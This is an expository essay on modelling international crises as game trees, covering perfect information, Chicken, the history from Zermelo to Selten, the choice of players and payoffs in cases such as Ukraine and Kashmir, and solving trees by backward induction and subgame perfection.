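# Modelling international crises as game trees: perfect information and backward induction

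## Game trees and perfect information

A game tree is a diagram of decisions that two or more parties make in turn. Each decision point has one branch for each available choice, and each branch leads to another decision or to an ending. Zagare and Slantchev, in *Game Theory and Other Modeling Approaches*, use "game" for any situation whose outcome depends on the choices of more than one actor. An international crisis fits this definition. For example, one state demands something, another refuses, and the first must decide whether to attack. Political scientists draw such crises as trees and solve them by backward induction, which means finding the best choice at the last decision and then working back to the first. Whether the solutions explain what governments do is contested.

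In the lecture notes *National Security Strategy*, Slantchev (2014) describes a small crisis game between a challenger and a defender. The challenger moves first and either makes a demand or leaves the status quo in place, which ends the game. If it makes a demand, the defender either gives way, which also ends the game, or resists. If the defender resists, the challenger either attacks or backs down. The tree therefore has three decision points with two branches each, and four endings.

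The tree does not yet include the players' preferences. To add them, we give each player a payoff at each ending, a number that measures how good that ending is for the player. Slantchev gives two sets of payoffs, one for a challenger that would rather back down than fight and one for a challenger that would rather fight. We call the first kind of player soft and the second kind hard (Slantchev calls them weak and tough). The challenger's payoff comes first in every pair.

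| How the crisis ends | Soft challenger | Hard challenger |
|---|---|---|
| No demand (status quo) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Demand; the defender gives way | 10, −10 | 10, −10 |
| Demand; resistance; the challenger backs down | −10, 10 | −10, 10 |
| Demand; resistance; attack | −12, −12 | −1, −15 |

When players choose every step in the tree, only the ranking of each player's payoffs matters, so a payoff of −12 could just as well be −11 or −500. The sizes matter once the tree contains a chance move, a point where known probabilities, rather than a player, determine the next step. The usual rule is then to weight each payoff by its probability. For example, an even chance of war or the defender's concession gives the soft challenger an expected payoff of (−12 + 10) / 2 = −1, which is slightly worse than the status quo.

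Apt and Simon's *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* defines an extensive game, the textbook term for a game in tree form, as a set of players, a tree, a rule for whose turn it is at each decision point, and a payoff for every player at every ending. The tree has a single starting point, and exactly one branch leads into every other point, so only one sequence of moves leads to each point. If a crisis can reach the same military situation by two routes, the tree contains that situation twice, and a player may act differently in the two places.

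### Strategies

In game theory, a strategy is a full plan that names a choice at every point where the player might have to move. *Some introductory notes on game theory*, the appendix to a book on deterrence theory, illustrates this with a simplified version of poker. "Fold if the card is red" is not a strategy, because it doesn't cover a black card. The plan should be complete enough that a referee could use a written copy to play the whole game for the player.

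The defender in the demand game moves at only one point, so it has two strategies, resisting and giving way. The challenger moves at two points and has four: demand and attack if resisted, demand and back down if resisted, make no demand but attack if resisted, and make no demand but back down if resisted. The last two look odd because a challenger that makes no demand never meets resistance, but its strategy must still specify how it would respond.

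Choices that are never reached still affect the choices players make. Suppose the soft challenger stays quiet. To judge whether that is wise, we need to know that a demand would have earned the challenger 10 if the defender gave way, and −10 or −12 if the defender resisted. Whether the defender should resist depends in turn on the challenger's next move, since resisting earns the defender 10 if the challenger backs down and −12 if it attacks. So the challenger's decision about attacking, which play never reaches, helps determine whether it makes the demand at all. Likewise, when deterrence succeeds, nobody has to carry out the threat, and it appears in the model only as a choice off the path of play.

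Any pair of strategies, one for each side, determines a single path through the tree. The challenger's four strategies and the defender's two make eight pairs, but the tree has only four endings. Four of the pairs lead to the status quo, two to the defender's concession, one to war and one to the challenger's retreat. An observer who sees only that nothing happened therefore cannot tell which of four pairs of strategies the two sides held.

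### Perfect and complete information

A game has perfect information when whoever moves has seen every earlier move, including any chance event. Chess is the standard example. Game theorists group the decision points that a player cannot tell apart into an information set, and usually draw a dashed line between them. Perfect information then means that every information set contains just one point.

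Complete information is a different condition: every player knows the tree and everyone's payoffs. A game can meet either condition without the other. Take the demand game again, and suppose that the defender does not know whether it faces the soft challenger or the hard one. It has watched every move, so nothing about the play is hidden from it, but it does not know whether war is worth −12 or −1 to the other side. Information about moves is perfect and information about payoffs is incomplete. (The standard treatment, due to the economist John Harsanyi, recasts private payoffs as an opening chance move that only one player sees, and so formally turns such a game into one of imperfect information.)

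In the opposite case, information is complete but imperfect. For example, two governments might know each other's payoffs exactly but each have to decide whether to mobilise before it can learn the other's decision.

Perfect information is a strong assumption about a crisis because it rules out secret deployments and orders that two governments issue simultaneously.

### Chicken as a matrix

The two governments deciding on the same night are playing a version of Chicken, named after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Chicken was a favourite model of Cold War confrontation. Each side either escalates or holds back, without seeing what the other does. If both escalate, there is a disaster worth −5 to each. If only one does, it wins 1 and the other loses 1. If neither does, both get 0. Because neither choice can depend on the other, a table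 holds the whole game:

| | Defender escalates | Defender holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Challenger escalates** | −5, −5 | 1, −1 |
| **Challenger holds back** | −1, 1 | 0, 0 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only its own. This game has two in pure strategies, meaning strategies that involve no randomization. In each, one side escalates and the other holds back. If the challenger escalates and the defender holds back, the challenger would drop from 1 to 0 by holding back, and the defender from −1 to −5 by escalating. The same reasoning applies with the roles reversed. The other two outcomes are not equilibria because either side could do better by changing its strategy alone. If both hold back, either could get 1 instead of 0 by escalating, and if both escalate, either could improve from −5 to −1 by holding back.

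There is also a third equilibrium, in which each side escalates with probability 0.2. Against such an opponent, escalating has an expected payoff of 0.2 × (−5) + 0.8 × 1 = −0.2 and holding back has an expected payoff of 0.2 × (−1) + 0.8 × 0 = −0.2, so neither choice is better. Both sides escalate, and disaster follows, with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04.

This is a weak prediction, because either side may win and the table gives no reason to expect one winner rather than the other. Zagare and Slantchev also point out that theorists used Chicken to explain the long peace between the superpowers, even though the outcome in which both sides hold back is not one of the game's pure equilibria.

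Part of the trouble is what the matrix hides. It has no place for who moves first or for who sees what. Suppose that the challenger moves first and the defender watches before it replies. The payoffs stay as they were, but the defender now has two decision points, one after escalation and one after restraint, and so it has four strategies where it had two. Slantchev lists them, and the table grows accordingly:

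| | Always escalate | Do what the challenger did | Do the opposite | Never escalate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Challenger escalates** | −5, −5 | −5, −5 | 1, −1 | 1, −1 |
| **Challenger holds back** | −1, 1 | 0, 0 | −1, 1 | 0, 0 |

The two middle columns are new. A defender can carry out the familiar deterrent threat "We will escalate if you do, and only then" only if it can see the challenger's move.

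Seeing the other player's move matters more in some games than in others. Apt and Simon take two textbook games with simultaneous choices and let one player go first in each. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both players still defect in the only equilibrium. In Matching Pennies, each player shows heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. This game has no equilibrium in pure strategies when the players choose simultaneously, but the second player wins every time after seeing the first coin.

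Listing every full plan turns any game tree into a matrix, as in the four-column table, but the lecture notes *Extensive Games and Subgame Perfect Equilibrium* describe the timing as "lost" in that form. The matrix cannot represent a player reconsidering its plan halfway through. This is a serious omission when modelling a crisis, because governments do reconsider, typically just after the other side has done something.

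### From chess to empty threats

The formal study of such games began with chess. In 1913 the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo published what historians generally count as the first theorem of game theory. *On Zermelo's theorem* (Amir and Evstigneev, 2017) repeats its usual modern statement, that either White can force a win, Black can force a win, or both can force at least a draw. Schwalbe and Walker translated Zermelo's paper in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory* (1997) and found that this statement covers only a minor part of it, and that several other results textbooks attribute to Zermelo are not in it.

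Zermelo wanted to define a winning position mathematically, without relying on vague ideas such as a "perfect player". He proposed that White is in a winning position exactly when there is a collection of continuations, all ending in a win for White, that includes a reply to every move Black might make. If no such collection exists, White may still be able to put off defeat for ever, which amounts to a draw. If White cannot do that either, Black can force a win.

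Zermelo was more interested in how long a forced win can take, and he argued that it never takes more moves than the game has positions. A longer win would have to pass through some position twice, and White could have played on the first visit what it played on the second. The Hungarian mathematician Dénes König noticed a gap in this argument, which assumes that Black would also play the same way on both visits. Zermelo then supplied a different proof. Soon afterwards László Kalmár, another Hungarian, made the original idea work by showing that a player who can force a win can always do so without repeating a position.

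Zermelo did not use backward induction. He set no stopping rule, so a game could go on forever and have no last move to reason back from. He also left open whether the opening position in chess is already won for one side, remarking that chess would lose its character as a game if the question were answered exactly. Schwalbe and Walker think the first proof by backward induction came three decades later, in John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944).

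Chess is a limited guide to crises, because one player's win is the other's loss, whereas both sides can lose a war. Von Neumann and Morgenstern also concentrated on games of pure opposition, but they gave the tree a general, though awkward, definition. According to *The Category Gm for Extensive-Form Games* (2021), they treated each point in a tree as a set of outcomes, while in 1953 the mathematician Harold Kuhn made the points abstract objects and separately specified the lines that join them. Kuhn's version is essentially the tree that people draw today.

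Kuhn was motivated by the problem of information. Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier (2021), in *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form*, quote his claim that a geometrical model "clarifies the delicate problem of information". His model does this with information sets. Kuhn required a strategy to name the same choice at every point within one set, so the defender has two strategies in simultaneous Chicken but four when it can see the other side's move. According to *Acyclicity of Preferences, Nash Equilibria, and Subgame Perfect Equilibria* (2007), Kuhn also showed that sequential games have a Nash equilibrium.

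The German economist Reinhard Selten ran into the opposite problem of too many equilibria. In the early 1960s he was studying competition among a few firms in a market with sluggish demand. He recalls in his autobiographical sketch, *Reinhard Selten*, that he found a solution that seemed natural, but the game had many others. To distinguish his solution from the rest, he defined subgame perfection in a 1965 paper. In a game of perfect information, a subgame is any decision point together with everything that can follow it. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a set of strategies that is a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches.

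In the *Award ceremony speech* for the 1994 Nobel prize in economics, which Selten shared with Harsanyi and John Nash, Mäler explained that some Nash equilibria depend on empty threats, which the player would have no interest in carrying out if the occasion came. There is one in the version of Chicken where the defender sees the challenger's move before choosing. If the defender plans to escalate whatever happens and the challenger holds back, the challenger gets −1, which beats the −5 it would get by escalating, and the defender gets 1, the best payoff in the table. Neither gains by changing its own plan, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But it depends on the defender being ready to take −5 when it could get −1, and the defender never has to do so because the challenger never escalates.

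Selten did not expect anyone to quote the 1965 paper much, and says it became known almost entirely for this one definition. He soon decided that the definition did not remove every unreasonable equilibrium and published a stricter one in 1975. He and the political scientist Amos Perlmutter also developed what they called the scenario bundle method, a systematic way of building simple game models of particular international conflicts, though they never formally published their results. Selten liked that Perlmutter's judgement of the facts was not yet "contaminated by mathematical models".

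## Choosing the players, moves, endings and payoffs

Slantchev's demand game is general and doesn't represent any particular states or dispute. To model an actual crisis, we have to decide who the players are, where the game starts and ends, which acts count as moves, and how each side values each ending. These decisions can determine the answer before anyone solves the tree. They can also vary widely. Researchers have recently modelled the origins of the war in Ukraine, for example, in very different ways.

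### Who counts as a player

Most crisis models treat a state as a single player with one set of preferences, which political scientists call the unitary-actor assumption. Corneo (2026), in *Narratives as Separating Equilibria*, makes this assumption in a two-player game between the United States and Russia about the long prelude to the war in Ukraine. After the Cold War, the United States either cooperates with Russia on European security or expands NATO eastward without Russia. If the United States cooperates, Russia either cooperates too or later uses its recovered strength to start a war. If the United States expands NATO, Russia either attacks Ukraine or acquiesces. If Russia acquiesces, the United States either settles for cooperation or starts a war itself once Ukraine has joined the alliance. Ukraine and NATO's European members make no decisions in this game.

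*The Alliance Dilemma and the Onset of War* (Rosa and Benati, 2025) models Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 with three players. Russia and Ukraine each concede or stand firm, and US/NATO supports Ukraine or does not, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 outcomes. The game can therefore represent Ukraine's decision to resist, which surprised Russia, whereas a two-player game between the great powers has to assume it. But the three-player game treats the Western allies as one player, even though American and British intelligence services were warning of an invasion that most of their European colleagues didn't expect.

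A reasonable rule is to make a government a separate player if its choices could have changed the ending and its aims or beliefs differed from those of its allies. Germany and Austria-Hungary both qualify in July 1914, because Berlin urged restraint near the end and Vienna pressed on regardless. France kept out of the crisis of 1908–1909 over Austria-Hungary's annexation of Bosnia, so a model of that crisis with only Austria-Hungary and Russia loses less by omitting it. Limiting the number of players keeps the model manageable, since each new player with two options doubles the number of outcomes to rank.

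### Where the story starts and stops

The first decision in the tree determines what counts as the status quo and which side is the challenger. On 22 April 2025, a terrorist attack killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India accused Pakistan of orchestrating the attack, which Pakistan denies, and launched strikes on 7 May. BASIC's *Unpacking the May 2025 India–Pakistan Crisis* (2026) devotes a section to the two sides' different views of where the crisis started and which moves escalated it. If a tree starts with a Pakistani decision to back the attack, Pakistan is the challenger and the strikes are a response, but if it starts on 7 May, India is the challenger, even if the two trees are identical from then on.

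In *Conflict Among Nations* (1977), the political scientists Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing described a crisis as a sequence of precipitant, challenge and confrontation. The precipitant is the event that moves a state to act, the challenge is its attempt to coerce the other side, and the confrontation follows if the other side resists. This sequence fits the demand game well, with the precipitant left as background.

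The modeller has some discretion over where a tree starts, and this can change who counts as the challenger. If the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 began when the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles on the island, the challenge is President Kennedy's demand for their removal, and the United States is the challenger. *Explaining Limited Conflicts* (Kilgour and Zagare, 2007) instead cites the crisis as a case where a challenger met an unexpected limited response, which makes the Soviet Union the challenger. I don't think either version is wrong. A tree that starts with Kennedy's demand can help explain why he chose a blockade, but explaining why the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev sent the missiles requires a tree that starts earlier.

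The modeller must also decide where the game ends. Kilgour and Zagare note that all conflicts end, normally because one side gives in, but they leave surrender out of their tree and assume that the payoffs for war already account for the ways it could go. In Corneo's game, every war is an ending, and its payoff is explicitly the average of the payoffs for victory and defeat, weighted by their probabilities. If Russia values victory at 10, defeat at −20 and peace at 0, a war it has an even chance of winning is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−20) = −5, which is less than peace.

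Ending the game at the outbreak of war is fine if we only want to know why war broke out. It is less satisfactory if the players were thinking about later decisions. For example, Corneo's game treats the 2014 seizure of Crimea as a decisive war, though the fighting continued and grew into the invasion of 2022.

### Which acts count as moves

A tree that included everything governments do in a crisis would be useless. Kilgour and Zagare decide which acts matter by using the economist Thomas Schelling's description of escalation as the deliberate crossing of a "saliency", a real or psychological barrier. They require that both sides have complete and accurate information about whether anyone has crossed it, and that crossing it escalates the conflict substantially. The first use of a nuclear weapon is an obvious example. A slow increase in shelling usually isn't, because neither side could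 say on which day the shelling crossed the line.

The condition about information also helps justify a model with perfect information, since a player can only respond to a step it can see. The Pahalgam attack is a problem here because the two governments disagree about whether Pakistan took any step at all, even though everyone knew the attack had happened.

A game tree of a crisis should have few thresholds. In 1965, the strategist Herman Kahn published an escalation ladder with 44 rungs, running from an "ostensible crisis" to all-out nuclear war. The ladder is a useful catalogue of options but makes a poor game tree. If players can skip rungs, each of the 42 rungs between the bottom and the top is either used or skipped, so there are 2⁴² (about 4.4 trillion) ways up, and the tree needs a separate path for each. Kilgour and Zagare use a single threshold, which separates limited from all-out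 conflict.

Leaving out rungs or changing which jumps are possible can change the result. *Impartial Combinatorial Games and the Nuclear Escalation Ladder* (2026) studies ladders that have rules about how far a player may climb but no payoffs. In a simple game of this type, two sides take turns climbing at least one rung, and whoever reaches the top loses. Suppose four rungs remain. If a side can climb one or two rungs at a time, the side about to move loses, because it must leave three or two rungs, and its opponent can then climb to the rung just below the top. If jumps of three are also allowed, the side about to move wins by climbing three rungs, which leaves its opponent with only the final step.

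Whether the position is safe for a player therefore depends on which jumps are permitted, and the paper acknowledges that translating military doctrine into a list of jumps requires interpretation. I think the requirement to keep climbing is a bigger limitation, since real governments can usually stop.

### Testing for perfect information

Once the moves are in place, we can test for perfect information by checking, at each decision point, whether the player about to move knows everything that has happened so far. If this fails at any point, the game does not have perfect information.

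Deng, Wang and Savani (2025), in *From Natural Language to Extensive-Form Game Representations*, include a game called "Nuclear Crisis" among the examples for their work on turning written descriptions into game trees automatically. Country B has provoked Country A, and play goes as follows:

- A ignores the provocation, which ends the game, or escalates.
- If A escalates, B backs down, which ends the game, or escalates too.
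- If both have escalated, A retreats or detonates a nuclear weapon.
- B then retreats or detonates, without knowing what A has just done.

The tree has five decision points and six endings. A passes the test at both of its decision points, and B passes at its first. B makes its last move at one of two decision points, one after A has retreated and one after A has detonated, and B can't tell which it has reached. These two points form one information set, so the game has imperfect information.

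A chooses before B in the description, but B can't see A's move, so the choices are equivalent to simultaneous ones. The last stage is a game of Chicken, with detonating in place of escalating. Backward induction can't solve it because B's best choice depends on A's move, which B doesn't know. To use backward induction, we have to change the model so that B sees A's decision. That may be sensible for a crisis with good early warning, but we should defend it as a claim about the crisis.

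Corneo's game does not have perfect information, even though both states see every move. Each state is either "greedy" or "security-seeking", and only the state itself knows which. Without the types, the game has four decision points, two for each state, and five endings. In the full tree, Harsanyi's opening chance move picks one of the four combinations of types, and the whole game is repeated after each, which gives 16 decision points besides the chance move and 20 endings. Neither state can distinguish versions that differ only in the other's type. Corneo therefore warns that his diagram shows the sequence of events and is not the game tree.

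Rosa and Benati's players move simultaneously, so their game doesn't have perfect information either. That choice has some merit, because Russia had to commit its army before it could see how much help Ukraine would get, and the West had to decide how firmly to commit itself before it knew whether Russia would invade. But with simultaneous moves, no player can respond to the first days of fighting.

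### When a ranking is enough

The demand game needs only a ranking of its endings, so Zagare's *Perfect Deterrence Theory* uses just the numbers 4 (best) to 1 (worst) for a game with the same structure. In one version, the challenger ranks the defender's concession first, the status quo second, its own retreat third and war last, and the outcome is the status quo. If the challenger instead prefers war to retreat and nothing else changes, it makes its demand and the defender concedes. Getting the order of those two endings right is therefore more useful than arguing over exactly how bad war would be.

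When a player is uncertain about the other side, or when the game includes chance moves, ranking the outcomes is not enough, because the player has to compare gambles. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed how to assign numbers to outcomes that make such comparisons meaningful. For example, a government might prefer winning to the status quo and the status quo to war. We set winning at 1 and war at 0. If the government considers the status quo exactly as good as a gamble with an 80% chance of winning and a 20% chance of war, the status quo is worth 0.8. Adding the same amount to all of a player's payoffs, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't affect any choice, so Corneo can set the payoff for peace at zero.

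Rosa and Benati's game shows what goes wrong if we treat a ranking as a set of such numbers. They score each player's eight outcomes from 8 (best) to 1 (worst). For 2022, they find no equilibrium without randomization, but they calculate one in which Russia invades with probability 2/3 and the West supports Ukraine with probability 5/6. They warn against taking these figures literally. In equilibrium, Russia's probability of invading, p, has to make the West indifferent between supporting Ukraine and not supporting it. The West's expected score is 2p + 4(1 − p) with support and 1p + 6(1 − p) without it, and the two are equal when p is 2/3. But the 1, for a Ukraine that fights alone, only means "worst". If we replace it with −10, the ranking is unchanged but p falls to 1/7.

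Nobody can offer governments a series of gambles and record their choices, so the payoffs in crisis models are always partly invented. The best we can do is vary them and see which conclusions still hold. In the Ukraine example, the players randomize under any payoffs that preserve the ranking, but the probability of war depends on the exact numbers.

### Posited and inferred preferences

One way to rank the endings for each state is to build a tree for a particular crisis and work out which preferences would have made each observed move sensible, as the political scientist Harrison Wagner did for the missile crisis. Another is to assume preferences on general grounds, before looking at the outcome, and then check whether the model predicts what happened. For instance, Kilgour and Zagare assume that both sides would rather win than lose, and would rather do either at the lowest possible level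 of conflict.

Inferring preferences from the players' actions lets the model fit the case in detail. The main objection is that the model could hardly fail to fit, since the modeller chose the preferences to make it fit. A more specific problem is that different preferences can lead to the same action.

Historians' and political scientists' views of Austria-Hungary in 1914 illustrate this. Jack Levy argues that Vienna preferred a continental war to a negotiated peace, since it did everything it could to avoid mediation. William Jannen argues that Vienna didn't expect Russia to intervene. We can write both views as payoffs for Austria-Hungary, with numbers invented for the purpose:

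| Ending | Levy's view | Jannen's view |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiated peace | 0 | 0 |
| Local war against Serbia | 10 | 10 |
| Continental war | 5 | −50 |

With Levy's payoffs, attacking Serbia is better than negotiating no matter what Russia does. With Jannen's, the better choice depends on the probability r that Russia intervenes. Attacking is worth 10(1 − r) − 50r, which is more than 0 as long as r is less than 1/6. So an Austria-Hungary that dreaded a continental war but thought the risk was one in ten would attack, just like one that welcomed such a war. We therefore can't infer from the attack whose payoffs are right, and need evidence about what Austrian leaders believed, such as letters and minutes of meetings.

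A choice clearly reveals a preference only at the last decision in the tree, where the player has no later moves to predict. In the demand game, a challenger that attacks after meeting resistance shows that it prefers war to backing down. Making the demand shows much less about a challenger's preferences, because it may expect the defender to give in.

Corneo makes the same point about Ukraine. In one popular account, Russia attacked because it is expansionist. In a rival account, it was resisting an expansionist United States. Both fit the observed moves, in which NATO expands and Russia then attacks. Corneo asks what else would have to be true for each account to hold.

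The attack shows that Russia is greedy only if a security-seeking Russia would have held back. Suppose again that such a Russia values victory at 10 and defeat at −20, with an even chance of winning now and a 30% chance once Ukraine is in NATO. War now is worth −5, and war later is worth 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 20 = −11. If Russia thinks the United States will attack later with probability p, waiting is worth −11p, which is better than −5 only if p is below about 0.45. Above that, a security-seeking Russia also attacks now, so we can't infer Russia's motives from the attack. The attack is therefore evidence of Russian greed only if the United States looked fairly harmless to Moscow. Similarly, NATO expansion shows American greed only if a security-seeking United States would have refrained from it, which makes sense only if it thought Russia was probably not greedy. Corneo doubts both conditions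 and thinks it more plausible that the moves reveal neither side's type.

He gives both states a payoff of 0 whenever they end up cooperating, whether or not NATO has expanded, so expansion hurts Russia only by worsening its chances in a war. If the Russian government minded the loss of influence in itself, its payoff for cooperating after expansion would have to be lower.

Assuming preferences avoids circularity, but the assumed preferences can be wrong. According to Rosa and Benati, observers in the winter of 2021–2022 thought that Moscow's first choice was to freeze the existing situation in eastern Ukraine, followed by a limited conflict, with a large-scale war only as a last resort. The invasion showed that they had misjudged something. Rosa and Benati conclude that Russia's ranking had changed since 2014, and they also change the rankings of Ukraine and the West. They have evidence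 besides the outcome, such as the direction of the Russian deployment towards Kyiv and President Putin's speech on the day of the invasion. Still, success in both crises is not much of a test for a model that uses a new set of preferences for each.

### If war is always the worst ending

Many early theorists of nuclear strategy assumed that all-out war would be the worst outcome for everyone, and thought this too obvious to discuss. Kilgour and Zagare think only this can explain why Chicken was so common in the early literature, and note that more elaborate models from the 1980s made the same assumption.

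If war is a player's worst ending, its threat to start one is not credible, because giving way is always better. In the demand game, every challenger is then soft, meaning it would back down if resisted. The defender can therefore safely resist, and a challenger that foresees this never makes a demand. The tree then can't account for a deliberate war, and it's also hard to explain why anyone would fear one.

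Theorists have proposed several solutions. Schelling suggested that leaders might gain from pretending to be irrational. He also suggested that a crisis could get out of control, so that the risk of accidental war deters a state. Modelling this requires a chance move in the tree. Zagare complains that without such a device, the theory has to assume that leaders are rational when others deter them and irrational when they deter others. In his own solution, developed with Kilgour, some players are hard, meaning they prefer war to giving way, and others are soft.

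That seems right for wars in general. Governments sometimes prefer fighting to conceding, and some even prefer it to the status quo. Kilgour and Zagare's example is Germany in 1914, which wanted to invade Belgium whether or not the Belgians resisted. The old assumption is most plausible for a full nuclear exchange.

The number of kinds of war in the tree also matters. In Rosa and Benati's ranking for 2022, Russia's favourite outcome is a war in which the West does not support Ukraine, and its least favourite is a war in which the West does. A modeller who merged the two into a single ending called "war" could not place it correctly in Russia's ranking.

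## Solving the tree by backward induction

Backward induction starts with the last decisions in a tree because they are the easiest to settle. The player who moves there has nobody left to predict and only has to compare endings. Once we know what that player would do, the decision just before it becomes equally simple. The procedure is:

1. Find a decision point whose branches all lead to endings.
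2. Pick the branch that gives the player moving there its highest payoff, and write that choice down.
3. Replace the decision point with the ending that the choice leads to, including both players' payoffs.
4. Repeat until no decision points remain.
5. Collect the choices written down for each player. These are the players' strategies.

In Slantchev's demand game, the last decision is whether the challenger attacks or backs down after meeting resistance. The soft challenger gets −12 from war and −10 from backing down, so it backs down, and we replace that decision with its payoffs, −10 for the challenger and 10 for the defender. The defender then gets −10 from giving way and 10 from resisting, so it resists, and the same payoffs replace its decision. At the start, the challenger gets 0 from staying quiet and −10 from making a demand, so it stays quiet.

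The hard challenger gets −1 from war, and this changes the choice at every decision point:

| Decision | Soft challenger | Hard challenger |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger, after resistance | Backs down (−10 beats −12) | Attacks (−1 beats −10) |
| Defender, after a demand | Resists (10 beats −10) | Gives way (−10 beats −15) |
| Challenger, at the start | Makes no demand (0 beats −10) | Makes the demand (10 beats 0) |
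| Payoffs | 0, 0 | 10, −10 |

In *Backward Induction and Subgame Perfect Equilibrium*, Battigalli (2026) defines the procedure in terms of values. Let V_j(x) be what point x in the tree is worth to player j. At an ending, this is j's payoff. At a decision point x where player i moves, i chooses the next point y with the highest V_i(y), and then V_j(x) = V_j(y) for every player j. Each value depends only on values later in the tree, so we can compute them all by starting from the endings and working backward. For example, the defender's decision in the hard challenger's game is worth 10 to the challenger, which is all the challenger needs to know about that decision when it chooses whether to make its demand.

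### Three Nash equilibria in both games

We could instead list every strategy and look for Nash equilibria. With the soft challenger's payoffs, the matrix is:

| | Defender resists | Defender gives way |
|---|---|---|
| **Demand, attack if resisted** | −12, −12 | 10, −10 |
| **Demand, back down if resisted** | −10, 10 | 10, −10 |
| **No demand, attack if resisted** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **No demand, back down if resisted** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

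For the hard challenger, the top left cell is −1, −15 and the rest is the same.

If the defender gives way, the challenger gets 10 by making a demand and 0 by staying quiet, so in equilibrium it must make the demand. If the defender resists, the challenger loses by making any demand, so it must stay quiet. This leaves four pairs of strategies to check. The pair in which the defender gives way and the challenger would back down is not an equilibrium, because the defender could get 10 instead of −10 by resisting. The other three are equilibria in both games.

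Slantchev calls this "disturbing", since whether a challenger would fight ought to matter. It doesn't matter because the two games differ only in the payoffs for war. The Nash conditions compare the challenger's payoff for war with the 0 it gets by staying quiet, and the defender's payoff for war with the −10 it gets by giving way. War is worse in both comparisons in both games. A soft challenger differs from a hard one in how it ranks war against backing down, but that ranking affects its payoff only if it has made a demand and met resistance, which doesn't happen in any of the three equilibria.

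Backward induction does make that comparison, and it rejects two of the three equilibria in each game:

| Nash equilibrium | Soft challenger | Hard challenger |
|---|---|---|
| Demand, attack if resisted; defender gives way | Fails: the challenger would back down | **Survives** |
| No demand, back down if resisted; defender resists | **Survives** | Fails: the challenger would attack |
| No demand, attack if resisted; defender resists | Fails: the challenger would back down | Fails: the defender would give way |

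Backward induction rules out the equilibrium in the bottom row in both games, although with the soft challenger it leads to the correct outcome, the status quo. The challenger plans an attack it wouldn't carry out, and the defender would resist even though it expects the attack.

### Where the answer changes

Suppose that war is worth w to the challenger and v to the defender, and that the other payoffs stay as they are. Backward induction gives the following outcomes, leaving aside ties:

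| | v below −10 | v above −10 |
|---|---|---|
| **w below −10** | Status quo | Status quo |
| **w between −10 and 0** | Defender gives way | Status quo |
| **w above 0** | Defender gives way | War |

When w is below −10, the challenger is soft and the value of v makes no difference. The defender would still resist even if war were worth −1,000 to it, because it knows no attack would follow. Rasmusen (2005), in *Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information*, finds the same in a game about nuisance lawsuits. The plaintiff has a weak case and hopes the defendant will settle to avoid the cost of a trial, but a trial would cost the plaintiff more than it could expect to win. The defendant foresees that the plaintiff would drop the case and refuses to settle, however high its own legal costs would be.

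Schelling (1960) argues in *The Strategy of Conflict* that a plausible threat doesn't have to hurt the target more than it hurts the side making it. If the target believes that the other side will have to carry out the threat, the target only needs to compare its own payoffs, and how much the threat would hurt the other side is irrelevant to that comparison. The game theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa had held the more common intuition that a plausible threat has to mean "This will hurt you more than it hurts me".

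The outcome changes abruptly at the boundaries. With v at −12, a challenger that values war at −10.1 accepts the status quo, while one that values it at −9.9 makes its demand and wins. Nobody can measure how a government values war that precisely, so the model can't predict much when payoffs are near a boundary.

War occurs only in the bottom right cell. For example, if w is 2 and v is −5, the challenger would attack if resisted, the defender would rather fight than lose 10, and the challenger makes its demand because it prefers war to the status quo. War does not occur if the challenger prefers war to backing down but prefers the status quo to war. If w is −1 and v is −5, both sides would fight over a demand, so the challenger doesn't make one.

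War is rare here for a more general reason. The challenger can guarantee itself 0 by making no demand, and a defender that has received a demand can guarantee itself −10 by giving way. The game can therefore end in war only if war is worth at least 0 to the challenger and at least −10 to the defender. This argument holds only if each side knows the other's payoffs and war is something a player chooses, so it doesn't cover threats that work by risking an accident.

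### Subgame perfection

Backward induction finds a solution that is subgame-perfect in Selten's sense, meaning that it induces a Nash equilibrium in every subgame. The demand game has three subgames: the whole game, the part that begins with the defender's reply, and the challenger's final decision. In *Game Theory*, Slantchev (2008) tests the game's three Nash equilibria in each subgame, using a soft challenger and a war payoff of −15 for each side.

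The subgame that begins with the defender's reply has two Nash equilibria in pure strategies. Either the challenger would attack and the defender gives way, or the challenger would back down and the defender resists. This rules out the equilibrium of the full game in which the defender resists a challenger that would attack. In the subgame that contains only the challenger's final decision, the only equilibrium is to back down, which rules out the equilibrium in which the defender gives way for fear of an attack. Only the equilibrium that we found by backward induction is an equilibrium in both subgames.

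Rasmusen gives two reasons for using this standard: players should reconsider their best choice whenever they move, ignoring losses they have already suffered, and equilibria with empty threats stop being equilibria if there is even a small chance of a mistake. Suppose the soft challenger makes its demand and plans to attack if the defender resists, and the defender gives way. Planning to attack doesn't lower the challenger's payoff as long as the defender is certain to give way. But if the defender has a 1% chance of resisting by accident, planning to attack instead of backing down lowers the challenger's expected payoff by 0.01 × 2 = 0.02. The challenger does better by planning to back down, and a defender that knows this will resist on purpose.

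Subgame perfection also works in games where some moves are simultaneous, but a subgame has to start at a single decision point and can't split an information set. To solve such a game, we replace each simultaneous subgame with the payoffs from one of its Nash equilibria and continue backward. Suppose the challenger can either keep the status quo, worth 0, or start a simultaneous game of Chicken with the payoffs from the earlier matrix. Chicken has three equilibria. Starting the contest is worth 1 to the challenger if both sides expect the challenger to win, −1 if they expect the defender to win, and −0.2 if they expect both sides to randomize. The challenger therefore starts the contest only in the first case. All three solutions are subgame-perfect, so the method doesn't always give a single prediction.

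### Why a solution always exists

A finite game of perfect information has no simultaneous subgames to solve, so it always has a subgame-perfect equilibrium in pure strategies. Slantchev's 2008 notes trace the backward reasoning to Zermelo's paper on chess. According to Schwalbe and Walker, though, Kuhn was the first to mention Zermelo in connection with induction, in 1953.

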